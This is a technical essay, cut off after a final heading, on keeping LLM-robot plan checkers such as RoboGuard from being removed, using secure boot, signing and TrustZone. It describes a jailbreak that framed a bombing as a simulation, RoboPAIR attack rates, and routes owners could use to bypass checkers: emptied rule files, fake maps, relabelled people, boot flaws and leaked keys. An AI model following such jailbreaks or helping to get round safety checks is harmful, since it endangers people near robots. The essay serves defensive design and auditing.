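# Secure boot, trusted execution and attestation as anchors for robot safety checks

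## What a plan checker does and why an owner can remove it

Some robots take instructions in ordinary language. A large language model turns a typed or spoken request into a list of steps, and conventional control software carries them out. Language models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but the right wording can get around that training. On a robot, such a prompt jailbreak leads to physical movement instead of text. Several research groups have therefore built plan checkers, which are programs that compare the robot's proposed plan with a set of safety rules and, before the robot moves, block the plan if it breaks any of them.

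The owner of a robot, meaning the person or organisation that physically holds it, can open the case, rewrite the storage and replace parts, and may want to remove the plan checker. Makers of phones and game consoles have dealt with such owners for many years by using chips that run only software the maker has approved. Whether the same techniques could keep a plan checker running on a robot depends first on what the checker does and where in the robot it sits.

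### From an instruction to the motors

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tests a checker named RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled research robot with a depth camera, a laser scanner and an ordinary PC processor. An instruction to this robot goes first to the planner, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The planner also receives a text map of the places and objects the robot has seen and the routes between them. It replies with a sequence of commands from a short menu, such as `goto` for a place and `inspect` for an object.

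RoboGuard then accepts or refuses the sequence. Accepted commands go to the motion controller, a standard navigation package called Move Base, which works out a path and speed. Motor drivers turn the speed into electric current.

In one published test case, an attack prompt described a bombing as a simulation and told the robot to detonate explosives near people. The planner complied, found two people at a spot labelled `ground_21`, and proposed to drive there. RoboGuard refused the plan because it had already derived from the map a rule against driving to `ground_21`, where a person was standing. The simulation story had no effect on RoboGuard because it works from the rules, the map and the proposed commands, and never receives the user's prompt.

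*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, lists the connections between stages like these: message channels between the planning software and the rest of the system, then device drivers, then electrical signals or a data bus to the motors. A command that enters at any of these connections skips every earlier stage, including the checker.

### How RoboGuard decides

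The robot's designer starts by writing general rules in plain English. The main experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. A language model, again GPT-4o, reads the rules together with the current map and rewrites them as constraints on particular commands. It writes them in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, in which `G` means "always", `F` means "at some point", `!` means "not" and `->` means "implies". Two of its constraints read:

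- `G(!goto(person_1))`: never drive to person 1.
- `G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))`: after driving into doorway 1, leave it again.

RoboGuard joins all the constraints into one formula, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and".

The remaining work needs no language model. A conventional program converts the safety constraints, φ_safe, into an automaton, which is a set of states, some of them marked acceptable, with rules for moving between them. The program feeds the plan through the automaton one command at a time. If the last state is acceptable, the plan goes ahead; if not, the program returns φ_safe in place of the plan. Ravichandran and colleagues present this as a synthesis that keeps as much of the user's wish as safety allows, but the algorithm they print either accepts the whole plan or discards all of it.

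This second stage blocks any plan that violates φ_safe, but the guarantee is only as good as φ_safe.

### What the tests found

The test set had seven harmful behaviours, including planting a bomb, blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and driving into a person. Ten wordings of each gave 70 prompts, and the researchers ran every prompt in three kinds of simulated environment built from real maps, for 210 runs per attack. The strongest attack was RoboPAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt while others score the results, until the planner complies. RoboGuard reduced the share of RoboPAIR runs that produced an unsafe plan from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all of the harmless tasks.

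The attack did somewhat better when it ran against the guarded robot and could learn from its refusals. An attacker who saw only RoboGuard's decisions succeeded in 2.5% of runs, and one who could also read the map and the constraints succeeded in 5.2%. On the physical Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 prompts when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. With no failures in 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8% at the 95% confidence level, so the simulation results are more informative.

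Two groups have since run RoboGuard themselves. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the same 70 behaviours in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*. They found that 5.71% of attacks succeeded, rising to 10% when the attacker could see inside the checker. On longer instructions, most of which hid a harmful step among legitimate ones, 9.28% got through. Every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard did so because of a mistake in φ_safe. In one case, the instruction would have left an oven running with its door open, and GPT-4o wrote a constraint that forbade the robot to switch the oven off, which the automaton then enforced.

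*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result. The study tested six checkers in a household simulator with 300 unsafe instructions covering hazards such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. RoboGuard failed to intervene in 82% of the attacks. Harm followed in 23.85% of cases, compared with 47.74% without a checker. The robot, hazards and available commands all differed from those in the original study, so the results do not contradict each other. But they do suggest that the 2.3% figure, which came from a navigation robot with a handful of commands, should not be applied to very different robots. Hardware that protects a checker can at best preserve the protection the checker already gives.

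### A root of trust in name only

Ravichandran and colleagues call the model that writes the constraints the "root-of-trust LLM". In hardware security, a root of trust is the component, usually code and keys fixed in a chip, whose correctness everything else depends on and nothing else checks. RoboGuard's version is GPT-4o with a page of instructions and its randomness setting at zero. Everything else depends on this model and, as the oven example shows, nothing checks it. But no chip, key or signature secures it, so calling it trusted only means assuming that it will do its job.

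Other designs rely on the same assumption. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that examines a plan step by step, and lists "a trusted LLM that acts as a safety judge" among its assumptions.

The assumption is reasonable against the attacker these researchers have in mind, who only sends prompts. Wang and colleagues' attacker may write any instruction and may know how the robot makes decisions, but cannot alter the model or the surroundings. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) consider a stronger attacker in *AuthGuard-R*, which describes a program that checks each action against a mission the user has signed. This attacker may control the planner completely, but cannot modify the checking program or the motion controller, or inject commands after the check. Chepuri and Srivastava also state that their proofs do not cover physical extraction of keys or malicious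 authorised operators.

An owner can attempt everything on that list of exclusions. He can rewrite the robot's storage so that the checker never starts, or starts with an empty list of rules. He can also replace the main computer with his own, or leave it in place and connect another controller to the motor wires. None of these attacks requires a prompt that gets past a language model, and an attack has to work only once, whereas a prompt attacker has to start again after every refusal.

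The owner may not need to touch the checker. In one of the Jackal trials, the robot was told to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard produced no constraints. It added the constraint against driving to the person only after the robot's sensors had put the person on the map. Ravichandran and colleagues name the need for an accurate map as a main limitation. An owner could exploit it by giving the checker a map with no people on it. The checker would run correctly but still allow the robot to drive into someone.

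Adding more checkers would not make them much harder for an owner to remove. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) calls for layered guardrails, and Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) explains that with checkpoints at several stages, a single failure is less likely to compromise the whole robot. Layering helps against the oven mistake, but if all the checkpoints are in the same storage, an owner can remove them in a single rewrite.

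An owner can also remove a check that runs closer to the motors. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a later system from the RoboGuard team that infers safe and unsafe areas from camera images and corrects the robot's motion commands directly. CORE closes some gaps between plan and movement, but it is still a program upstream of the motor drivers.

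### Which owners, and what they can spend

Owners differ in what they want and what they can bring to bear, and a protection that stops one may be irrelevant to another.

A hobbyist wants to run his own software, or to see whether he can. He has little money but a lot of time. He may not object to the checker, but it is bundled with the lock he is breaking, so he removes both. He also tends to publish instructions, which matter more than his one robot because they let people with none of his skill repeat the unlock.

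A business that wants its robot to do more work has commercial reasons to remove a plan checker. Among the checkers that Wang and colleagues measured, RoboGuard added an average of 7.59 seconds of its own processing to each harmless task. RoboSafe stopped the most attacks but also blocked 91% of harmless instructions, which would make a warehouse robot close to useless. A business can hire engineers or buy an unlocking service to remove the checker, and it can spread the cost over a fleet. But it could also lose the warranty, the maker's updates and its insurance, and weaken its position in court after an accident. A lock that is expensive to break and leaves evidence when broken may therefore be enough to deter a business.

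Someone who intends harm may need only one robot for an afternoon. He doesn't care about losing the warranty or updates, and he can ruin several machines while learning how to break into one. Evidence of tampering does little to deter someone who expects to be found out or doesn't care. Such attackers' resources range from almost nothing to those of a state. They can also choose the least protected robot on the market or build their own, so stronger protection on one model may only change which model they buy.

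For all three, the time and money needed to unlock the first robot matter less than what it takes to unlock the next one. The hobbyist and most businesses will give up if every robot needs a day in a laboratory, but they won't have to if one laboratory's work produces a file that anyone can load.

### The standard from 1972

The US Air Force faced an earlier form of this problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A user might write a program to modify the operating system and switch off its controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed what engineers now call a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks the user's permissions every time a program tries to access something. It has to meet three requirements.

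1. It must always be invoked, so that no request reaches its target without a check. The modern name for this is complete mediation.
2. It must be tamper-proof.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

A plan checker is a reference monitor for motion. RoboGuard is a poor one, though it is a research prototype built for another purpose. It sits between the planner and the motion controller, Move Base, because the researchers put it there, and their design gives Move Base no way to tell a checked destination from an unchecked one. RoboGuard's program, rules and instructions are files on a PC.

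Only part of the plan checker can meet the third requirement. The automaton check fits in ten lines of pseudocode plus a published logic library, and a competent team could verify it. Nobody can verify GPT-4o in the same way. Testing can't replace verification, for a reason Anderson gave about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers of the day. If a team fails to break in, the security of the system is still unknown.

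One remedy is a checker with no language model in it, such as AgentSpec, which matches each action against fixed rules. Anderson's third requirement favours this kind of program, and AgentSpec took almost no time to run in the tests by Wang and colleagues. However, it was the weakest of the six, with harm in 35.55% of attacks. With Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model trained for safety screening, harm occurred in 20.10% of attacks in its best configuration, and the check took under a second. A model like that might run inside protected hardware, but it is far too large for anyone to analyse completely. A designer therefore probably has to compromise on the third requirement to get a checker worth protecting.

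Anderson also warned that security added to a finished system has little chance of working, and plan checkers are additions almost by definition. RoboGuard's designers wanted it to work with any planner, and Wang and colleagues list plug-and-play installation as an advantage of the approach in general. A checker that can be installed without changing the rest of the robot can usually be removed just as easily.

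The robot's case is harder than the Air Force's in one respect. In 1972, a malicious user worked at a terminal, and guards and locked doors kept him away from the machine. Anderson's panel could treat physical break-ins as a serious but well-understood problem. A robot's owner has the machine in his garage, so "tamper-proof" has to cover attacks with screwdrivers and soldering irons as well as attacks by programs.

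### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

Defenses against such an owner usually start with detecting changed software. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same number, changing one letter gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same number. A chip that stores the 32-byte hash of the maker's checker can therefore verify that the installed checker, which may be several gigabytes, is the one the maker shipped.

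A stored hash matches only one version of the software, but makers need to send out updates. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a short value, the signature, from the hash of each new version. The maker sends the signature with the file. The robot uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature belongs to this file and came from the holder of the private key, but the public key can't be used to produce new signatures. If the owner deletes one safety rule, the hash changes and the old signature no longer matches.

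Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a signature on a mission does not prove that the mission is safe or correctly written. A maker could likewise sign a checker that forbids switching off ovens, and the robot would accept it.

The signature check is a program and the public key is data, so an owner who can rewrite storage can replace both, putting in his own key or a check that always succeeds. A second program could check the first, but then something would have to check the second. The chain of checks must therefore start with code and a key (or the hash of a key) that nobody can rewrite, because the manufacturer fixed them in the silicon. These are the root of trust in the hardware sense. In secure boot, each program starting from this root verifies the next before running it, until the chain reaches the plan checker. Related hardware can isolate the checker from the robot's other software,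 in a trusted execution environment, or sign a report for outsiders listing the software the robot has loaded, which is called attestation.

On the Jackal, such a chain could have covered RoboGuard's program, rules and page of instructions to the model, but not GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's servers and reached the robot over a network connection that the owner controls.

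## Locking the start-up so that only the maker's software runs

If a robot has enough computing power to run its own language model, the chain of signatures can also cover the model. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a current computer module for robots, has enough power and supports secure boot, but the robot maker has to switch secure boot on. Some of the decisions involved can't be undone, and an owner who wants to remove the plan checker can exploit a mistake in almost any of them.

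### From power-on to the checker

At power-on, Thor runs a series of programs, most of which check a signature on the next.

1. The boot ROM, which NVIDIA builds into the chip, checks the first bootloader against a key hash in the chip's fuses. This is the root of trust.
2. Two small bootloaders, MB1 and MB2, prepare the hardware and load UEFI, a standard kind of firmware that PCs also use.
3. UEFI loads the operating system, which consists of a loader program, a settings file, the Linux kernel, a description of the hardware called the device tree, and the initrd. It checks all of these against a separate set of keys.
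4. The initrd, a small temporary file system containing a start-up script, finds the robot's main file system and hands control to it.
5. Linux starts the programs on the main file system. The plan checker would normally be one of them.

NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* says that the fuse-based check ends at UEFI. NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot* lists the files for UEFI to check, and that list ends with the files in step 3. A maker could therefore follow both documents exactly and still ship a robot without any signature covering its checker.

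### One fuse value for sixteen keys

A fuse is a bit that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. A group of fuses holding 1 (binary 001) can become 3 (011) or 5 (101), but not 4 (100). It is therefore practically impossible for an owner to overwrite the hash of the maker's key with the hash of his own, because his hash would need a 1 everywhere the maker's has one. A typical hash has 512 bits, about half of them 1, so the odds of that are roughly one in 2²⁵⁶.

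Thor accepts up to 16 signing keys, and the maker can sign boot software with any of them. Sixteen separate hashes of 64 bytes would take up 1,024 bytes of fuses, so NVIDIA uses a single hash of all the hashes:

PublicKeyHash = H(H(K₀) ‖ H(K₁) ‖ … ‖ H(K₁₅))

Here H is the hash function, K₀ to K₁₅ are the public keys, and ‖ joins values end to end. The signed software comes with the list of hashes, so the chip can check that the list matches the fuses and that the signing key is on the list.

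Changing any key would change the fuse value, so the maker has to create all the keys before burning that value. The basic example in NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File* has only one key, so a maker who copied it would have no replacement if that key leaked.

A maker with spare keys can revoke a leaked one by the method in NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation*. The maker sends out an update signed with a different key, along with a number in which each bit stands for one key. To revoke keys 0, 1 and 5, the number is binary 100011, or `0x23`. If the maker has switched on a fuse setting called the revocation policy, the chip revokes only keys numbered below the one in use, so an update signed with key 2 would revoke keys 0 and 1 but leave key 5 working. Thor also keeps two copies of its boot software in case an update fails, and it does not revoke a key that either copy still depends on, so the maker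 has to update both.

Nobody can revoke key 15. NVIDIA explains that on the older Jetson Orin, which has three keys, the system can always boot with software signed by the last one. The exception keeps makers from locking themselves out of their own robots, but if key 15 leaked, whoever held it could sign boot software for every robot with that fuse value for as long as the robots lasted. A careful maker would keep key 15 offline and sign its releases with the other keys.

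The maker burns the SecurityMode fuse last. The chip then blocks writes to all other fuses except a few reserved for the maker's own use, so the key hash and security settings become permanent, including any mistakes in them. If the maker skips this step, an owner can still write to fuses that the maker left blank, including those for encryption keys.

### The handover to UEFI

In UEFI, the Platform Key authorises changes to the Key Exchange Key, which authorises changes to `db`, a database of accepted signers. Another list, `dbx`, names signers and files to reject. UEFI runs a file only if its signer is in `db` and neither the signer nor the file is in `dbx`.

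A maker can switch on this check without burning any fuses, but NVIDIA strongly recommends doing both, because without burned fuses an owner can replace UEFI with a version that accepts everything. If the maker includes the check's keys when first writing the software to the robot, disabling the check requires rewriting the software, which takes the maker's signing key if the fuses are burned. If the maker adds the keys later from within Linux, an administrator can remove them, and NVIDIA recommends that method only for development.

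The main file system then also needs protection. NVIDIA's tools can encrypt it with a key that the robot obtains from its trusted execution environment at start-up. This stops an owner from taking out the drive and editing the checker on another computer. But encryption doesn't verify the files, so an owner who gains control of the running system can change the checker, and the altered version will be encrypted like the original.

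A better option for the checker is dm-verity, a Linux feature that keeps a tree of hashes for a read-only partition. It checks each block when a program reads it, so the robot doesn't have to hash several gigabytes of model weights before it can start. Only the hash at the top of the tree has to be in the signed set, for instance inside the initrd.

### What the signatures have to cover

Signing the checker's program file is only the beginning. An owner can defeat the checker by changing any of the following:

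- **Code.** This includes the libraries the program loads. For RoboGuard, one of these is the logic library that builds the automaton.
- **Rules.** These are the general safety rules and any constraints the designer has written in advance.
- **Model weights.** An owner could substitute a model that he has retrained to approve everything.
- **Configuration.** The instructions to the model belong here, along with any setting that turns the checker off or makes it less strict.
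- **Routing software.** If the owner can connect the planner directly to the motion controller, the checker will run perfectly and receive nothing to check.

Suppose a maker signs RoboGuard's program but leaves the rules in an ordinary text file so that customers can adapt them. The owner deletes the three rules and restarts the robot. Every signature is still valid, because no signed file has changed. The model now has no rules to translate, so φ_safe, the safety formula, contains no conditions. Every plan satisfies an empty formula, so the automaton approves whatever the planner proposes.

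The maker could still let customers add their own rules. If the program translates these separately and joins the results to the signed constraints with "and", the additions can only block more plans. The separation matters because, if a language model read both sets of rules together, the customer's text might change how it translated the maker's. The maker can't sign some information, such as the map the robot draws as it moves.

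The owner can also send input to a signed program through any unsigned file that the program reads. Kaiser's *Security Advisory*, published for the security firm ONEKEY on September 3, 2026, describes a flaw of this kind in NVIDIA's own start-up code. The script in the initrd read a configuration file from an unprotected partition, and a programming mistake allowed text in that file to run as commands. Secure boot accepted the script because it was genuine, so someone with physical access could take full control of Linux early in the start-up and obtain the key to the encrypted file system.

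The flaw affected three generations of Jetson, including Thor. ONEKEY reported it on May 20, but version 39.2.0, which NVIDIA released in June, still had it. Version 39.2.1 fixed it. When Kaiser published, there was no fix for the 38.x versions, which run only on Thor modules. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor* is written for 39.2.0, so a maker who followed it exactly would have built a locked robot that still had the flaw.

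### Why signed programs still let owners in

A signature covers a program's bytes when it is loaded and has no effect on what the program does with its input afterwards. Programs on a robot read files, network messages and camera images. If a program handles unexpected input badly, the input may overwrite part of the program's memory and make the program run an attacker's code, without changing any file on the disk.

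Flaws like this turn up regularly in Jetson software. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists an October 2025 authentication flaw in the Orin series' UEFI firmware. NIST's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) records another flaw in the initrd, disclosed in March 2026, that could let an attacker with physical access run code on Xavier, Orin and Thor. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced ten more on November 24, 2026. The most severe was a memory error in video-processing software that could let an attacker run code, and a robot's owner can easily supply video.

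Owners can also take their time looking for new flaws. NVIDIA's *UEFI Payload Encryption* covers a feature that encrypts the kernel and initrd, but Thor doesn't support it, so anyone who can read a Thor's storage can study the start-up script. NVIDIA can fix flaws in the script with an update, but a flaw in the boot ROM would usually last as long as the chip.

Some owners can stop the checker without exploiting a flaw, because they have administrator rights. In NVIDIA's standard set-up, the user creates an account when the robot first starts, then follows a guide that includes running commands with those rights. To prevent this, a maker has to remove the rights from the owner or put the checker where a Linux administrator can't reach it.

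### Old versions with valid signatures

After the maker fixes a flaw, the old version still carries a valid signature, so an owner who wants the flaw back can try to reinstall that version. Rollback protection is meant to prevent this. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes a scheme for the Orin series in which each piece of software has a version number and the chip stores a minimum version in fuses. The maker can raise this minimum, but nobody can lower it.

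On Thor, a maker can get a similar effect by revoking keys. If it signs the repaired boot software with key 1 and revokes key 0, everything signed with key 0 stops working. With 15 revocable keys, it can do this at most 15 times.

This wouldn't have blocked the initrd that Kaiser exploited, because UEFI checks the initrd with its own keys. The maker would also have to sign the repaired files with a new UEFI key and add the old key to `dbx`. An auditor can test the protection by installing last year's signed initrd or bootloader on an up-to-date robot. If the robot starts, the protection is incomplete.

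Revocation and rollback protection take effect only after the robot installs an update, so an owner can defeat both by keeping the robot offline. The old flaw then remains, and any leaked key still works. The maker can pressure the owner only by withholding something the robot needs until attestation shows that its software is current.

### Who can sign

The robot maker creates the signing keys for Thor, and whoever can use those keys can replace the checker on the whole fleet. If the private key is a file on an engineer's computer, someone can copy it without leaving a trace. A hardware security module, a device that produces signatures without releasing the key, makes that much harder. NVIDIA added support for signing Orin boot software this way in release 36.4.4. An auditor can ask the maker for a record of every signature, but that record won't be reliable if the key is kept as a file.

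Other companies may hold keys too. NVIDIA's *Security Keys List* includes an optional key that lets a platform vendor sign UEFI independently. If the robot maker uses this option, the vendor's security matters as much as the maker's.

Leaving the default keys in place is a simpler way to fail. NVIDIA's development software comes with private keys for signing firmware updates and programs that run in the trusted execution environment, and NVIDIA tells makers to replace them before production. Anyone can download the defaults, so an owner could use them to sign a program for the environment that is supposed to be closed to him. An auditor can easily find this mistake by comparing the robot's keys with the published ones. The start-up log may also show it. In a forum post about an older Jetson, *BSP 35.6.2 does not seem to boot properly when using UEFI secure boot*, a developer noticed the words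 "Test key is used" in the log.

The fuse data can include secret encryption keys, which also need protecting at the factory. NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning* describes how to encrypt the data at a secure site, so that workers on the factory floor can burn the fuses without being able to read it. NVIDIA's tools can also produce an unencrypted version for development. If an auditor finds that version on a production line, the maker should assume that any secrets in it have been exposed.

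### Recovery modes, debug ports and developer units

Jetson has a recovery mode in which the chip accepts software from another computer over USB. Once the key hash is burned, that software also needs a valid signature. Thor has a separate recovery partition. Since version 7.1 of NVIDIA's JetPack software, UEFI starts from that partition after three failed normal starts, which an owner can cause on purpose. The recovery system therefore has to be as current as the main one, and it must not be able to drive the motors without the checker. Makers can easily forget to update software that almost never runs, so an auditor should compare the two systems' version numbers.

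JTAG, a type of debug port for engineers, can let them halt a processor and change its memory, which would bypass every signature check. NVIDIA's reference settings for Orin include a fuse for disabling JTAG. The settings for Thor don't list a fuse of that name, so the maker has to find out from NVIDIA how to close debug access. According to Intel's *Security*, the company's platform for mobile robots accepts a debugger only with a signed token. The Thor developer kit also has a covered debug USB port that carries the start-up messages. An auditor can open the robot, connect to every port, and see whether any offers a boot menu, a login or access to memory.

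Users of NVIDIA's developer kit burn the fuses themselves, according to its quick-start guide, which implies that the kit arrives unlocked. A robot maker may sell or lend prototypes built from these kits, and whoever receives one could install any software on it. They could also study its checker to find ways around the checker on locked robots. The audit should include the serial number and fuse readings of each of these prototypes.

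A robot can also be recorded as locked when it isn't. NVIDIA's fuse-burning tool has a test option that goes through the whole process without burning any fuses and still ends with a confirmation message. A factory that left the option on could ship thousands of unlocked robots with records showing that the process succeeded. One developer posted a related problem on NVIDIA's forum under the title *FSKP eFuse Burning Appears Successful but nv_fuse_read.sh Returns All Zeros on Jetson AGX Thor*. Either the burning or the reading had failed, but the success message wasn't enough to tell which.

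### A checklist for the boot chain

The standard Linux command for checking secure boot isn't enough for an audit. It covers only the UEFI check, so a robot with no burned fuses can still report "SecureBoot enabled". An auditor with a production robot, bought through the same channels as any customer's, should be able to answer yes to all of these questions:

1. Do the fuses, when read from the chip itself, contain the maker's key hash, and is SecurityMode burned?
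2. Does the robot refuse to move after a change of one byte to the bootloader, the kernel, or the checker's code, rules, weights, configuration or routing software? Each needs a separate test.
3. Does it reject older signed versions of the boot software, the initrd and the checker?
4. Does the recovery system pass the same tests?
5. Are all the debug ports closed, and does the boot menu require a password that the owner doesn't have?
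6. Does the checker keep running when someone with the owner's highest level of access tries to stop it?
7. Are all of NVIDIA's default keys gone, and can the maker name everyone who is able to sign?
8. Did the maker prepare spare keys before burning the fuses, and has it ever rehearsed revoking one?

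## Isolating the checker from the rest of the robot's software

An owner who controls Linux can stop even a correctly signed plan checker, so the maker needs to run the checker where Linux can't reach it. The Arm processor cores in NVIDIA's Jetson modules and most phones provide such a place, a trusted execution environment called TrustZone. Phone makers already use TrustZone for encryption keys and copy-protected video.

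### Two worlds on one chip

Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) describes two worlds that take turns on the same processor core. The normal world contains Linux and its programs. The secure world contains a second, much smaller operating system, such as the open-source OP-TEE, and a few programs called trusted applications. Linux requests a secure service with a special instruction, which starts the secure monitor. This small program saves the state of one world, restores the state of the other and lets it run.

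The chip marks every memory access as secure or normal, in effect by adding one bit to the address. A controller in front of the main memory holds a table of regions and blocks any normal access to a secure region. Only secure software can change the table. The checker can read Linux's memory, but Linux gets an error if it tries to read the checker's.

Devices such as serial ports and sensors also belong to one world or the other. The chip's designer can fix the assignment, or start-up software can set it. If the motor port belongs to the secure world, Linux can't write to it directly and has to send its commands to the checker.

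Interrupts are signals that make a processor pause its current work to deal with a timer or a device. The secure world can give its own interrupts priority over those of Linux, and Linux can't block them. A secure timer can therefore take the processor away from Linux at regular intervals.

A checker needs protection for its memory, the motor port and its scheduling. If TrustZone protects only the memory, the owner can bypass the checker by sending commands to the motors from Linux. If the secure world also controls the motor port but Linux does the scheduling, the owner can't bypass the checker but can still choose when it runs.

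If the maker has set up all three, an owner who takes over the Linux kernel can still kill every Linux program, erase the disk and send the checker any message. But the owner can't alter the checker's code or rules, read its keys or use its devices.

The messages remain a weak point. They travel through normal memory, which both worlds can read, so Arm warns developers to assume any request might be malicious. For example, the owner could submit a harmless plan and swap in a different one just after the checker approves it. To prevent this, the checker has to copy the plan into its own memory, check the copy, and pass on only the copy.

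The maker must also decide what happens if the secure world's software fails its signature check at start-up. Arm suggests that a phone could start without it and lose only services such as key management. If a robot did the same, its owner could disable the checker by damaging one file, so the maker should instead prevent the robot from moving.

Isolation might even remove some owners' reason to attack the lock, because the maker could leave Linux open to customers and lock only the secure world. A hobbyist who just wants to run his own software could then do so without breaking the lock. But this works only if the checker doesn't rely on anything in Linux, and a checker that includes a large language model relies on Linux heavily.

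### Why a large language model fits badly

The secure memory on the processor chip is typically a couple of hundred kilobytes. A language model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up about four gigabytes even after compression to four bits per parameter, roughly 20,000 times the size of that memory.

The maker could set aside part of the robot's main memory for the secure world. Linux then couldn't use those gigabytes even between checks, unless the chip has a newer feature that can move memory between worlds while the robot is running. Main memory also sits outside the processor chip, where Arm warns that an attacker can read or change it more easily.

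Language models also need a graphics processor to run at a useful speed. Graphics processors send their own requests to memory, and some cannot mark them as secure or normal. The chip's designer can assign such a processor to one world, but if that is the secure world, the robot's planner and vision software cannot use it. Sharing it between the two worlds requires extra hardware to sort its requests, and probably means moving its driver, a very large program, into the secure world.

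A maker with enough memory and the right chip could still put a language model and a graphics driver in the secure world. But the secure world is easier to defend than Linux mainly because it contains so little code. These additions would remove much of that advantage, and the secure world would fail Anderson's third requirement because nobody could analyse it completely.

### A small check inside, a large model outside

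RoboGuard already divides its work between a language model and a conventional program. The model could stay in Linux or on a server and propose constraints, while the secure world would store the safety formula, φ_safe, and check plans against it.

Control engineers have used a similar division for years under the name Simplex. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine, and a simple one takes over when the machine nears an unsafe state. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (Hasan, 2019) applies the idea to TrustZone with a system called Contego-TEE. Ordinary control software runs in Linux, and a small program in the secure world checks its motor commands against fixed rules. One rule limits how many commands the software may send in each control period. If a command breaks a rule, the checker can either ignore it, leaving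 the motor on its last accepted setting, or substitute a safe command. Substitution matters for machines like drones, which may crash if the checker keeps ignoring commands.

The test inside can be very small. It doesn't even need RoboGuard's automaton, because a plan is a finite list of commands and a program can work out the answer directly. It starts at the last command and moves backwards, using two rules:

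- `G(a)` is true at a step if `a` is true there and `G(a)` is true at the next step, if there is one.
- `F(a)` is true at a step if `a` is true there or `F(a)` is true at the next step, if there is one.

The constraint `G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))` requires the robot to leave a doorway after entering it. If the plan ends with `goto(doorway_1)`, no later command can make the `F` part true, so the constraint fails and the checker blocks the plan. Checking a 200-part formula against a 20-command plan requires 4,000 true-or-false values, or 500 bytes, which fits easily in the chip's secure memory.

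### What the outside part still has to get right

The isolated test can't distinguish a good formula from a bad one. An owner who controls Linux can still replace the model's proposal with an empty formula, or change the map instead. `G(!goto(person_1))` protects a person only if she is labeled `person_1` in the map. If the owner's software relabels her `crate_4`, the formula no longer prevents the robot from driving to her.

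Part of the answer is to treat the model's proposal like a customer's own rules and join it to signed constraints, which the secure world stores where Linux can't remove them:

φ_safe = φ_fixed ∧ φ_proposed

A short program can also add constraints mechanically, such as forbidding `goto` for every object that the map labels as a person. But rules against secretly watching someone or blocking an emergency exit depend on context, which is why the designers used a language model. An owner who disables the model is left with a checker like AgentSpec, which performed worst of the six checkers in the household tests.

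To keep the rest of the protection, the maker has to protect the model too. One way is to keep Linux locked, with signed model weights and instructions, but then a single flaw in Linux reduces the checker to φ_fixed. Another is to run the model on the maker's server and have the server sign its constraints. The signature would have to cover the map and a fresh random number from the secure world, or the owner could reuse constraints issued for an empty room. The server would still rely on a map sent by the owner's robot.

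The map is the harder problem, because the vision software that builds it needs the graphics processor. The secure world could take over one simple sensor, such as a laser scanner, and stop the robot from driving toward anything nearby. This rule doesn't require a map or a way to recognize people. It would prevent many collisions but wouldn't stop a robot from carrying a bomb.

### When each check costs 66 milliseconds

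A check on individual motor commands has to finish before the next command is due. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023) measured the overhead of such checks on four machines: a small rover, a drone's flight controller, a robotic arm and a medical syringe pump. All four ran Linux and OP-TEE on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. The checks were simple. On the rover, for example, each wheel's speed had to be within a set range, and the steering had to match the rover's position on the line it was following.

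The rover's control program ran every 200 ms and sent four commands each time. When the secure world checked all four, the program took 261 ms and missed its deadline. Each switch to the secure world took about 66 ms, so the four switches account for nearly all of that time. The other three machines also missed their deadlines.

The researchers' solution, SCATE, checks a random selection of commands in each period. In the experiments, it checked half the commands, rounded down: two of four on the rover and the arm, two of five on the flight controller, and three of seven on the pump. The selection is random because an attacker could evade a fixed one by falsifying only the commands outside it.

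SCATE treats the choice as a game. The designer picks K of the N commands to check, the attacker picks any set of commands to falsify, and an optimisation program works out how often to use each selection. Designers can give important commands a higher weight, ω. Suppose that SCATE checks commands 2 and 3 while the attacker falsifies 1 and 2. The designer's reward is then

(ω₂ + ω₃) / (ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃)

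With equal weights, the result is two thirds, even though one of the two false commands reached the motors and command 3 was never attacked. The formula measures how much the checker inspected, which is a poor guide to how much harm it prevented.

All four machines met their deadlines with SCATE. Over 1,000 trials on each, it detected the attack an average of one to three control periods later than a full check would have. Delays were longest on the arm, where detection took at least 12 extra periods, or three seconds, in the slowest 1% of trials. Hasan and Mohan argue that physical inertia makes such delays tolerable, since a drone doesn't hit the ground the moment its propellers stop. That is reasonable for a delay of one period, but an arm can injure someone standing next to it in much less than three seconds.

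### An owner can keep trying

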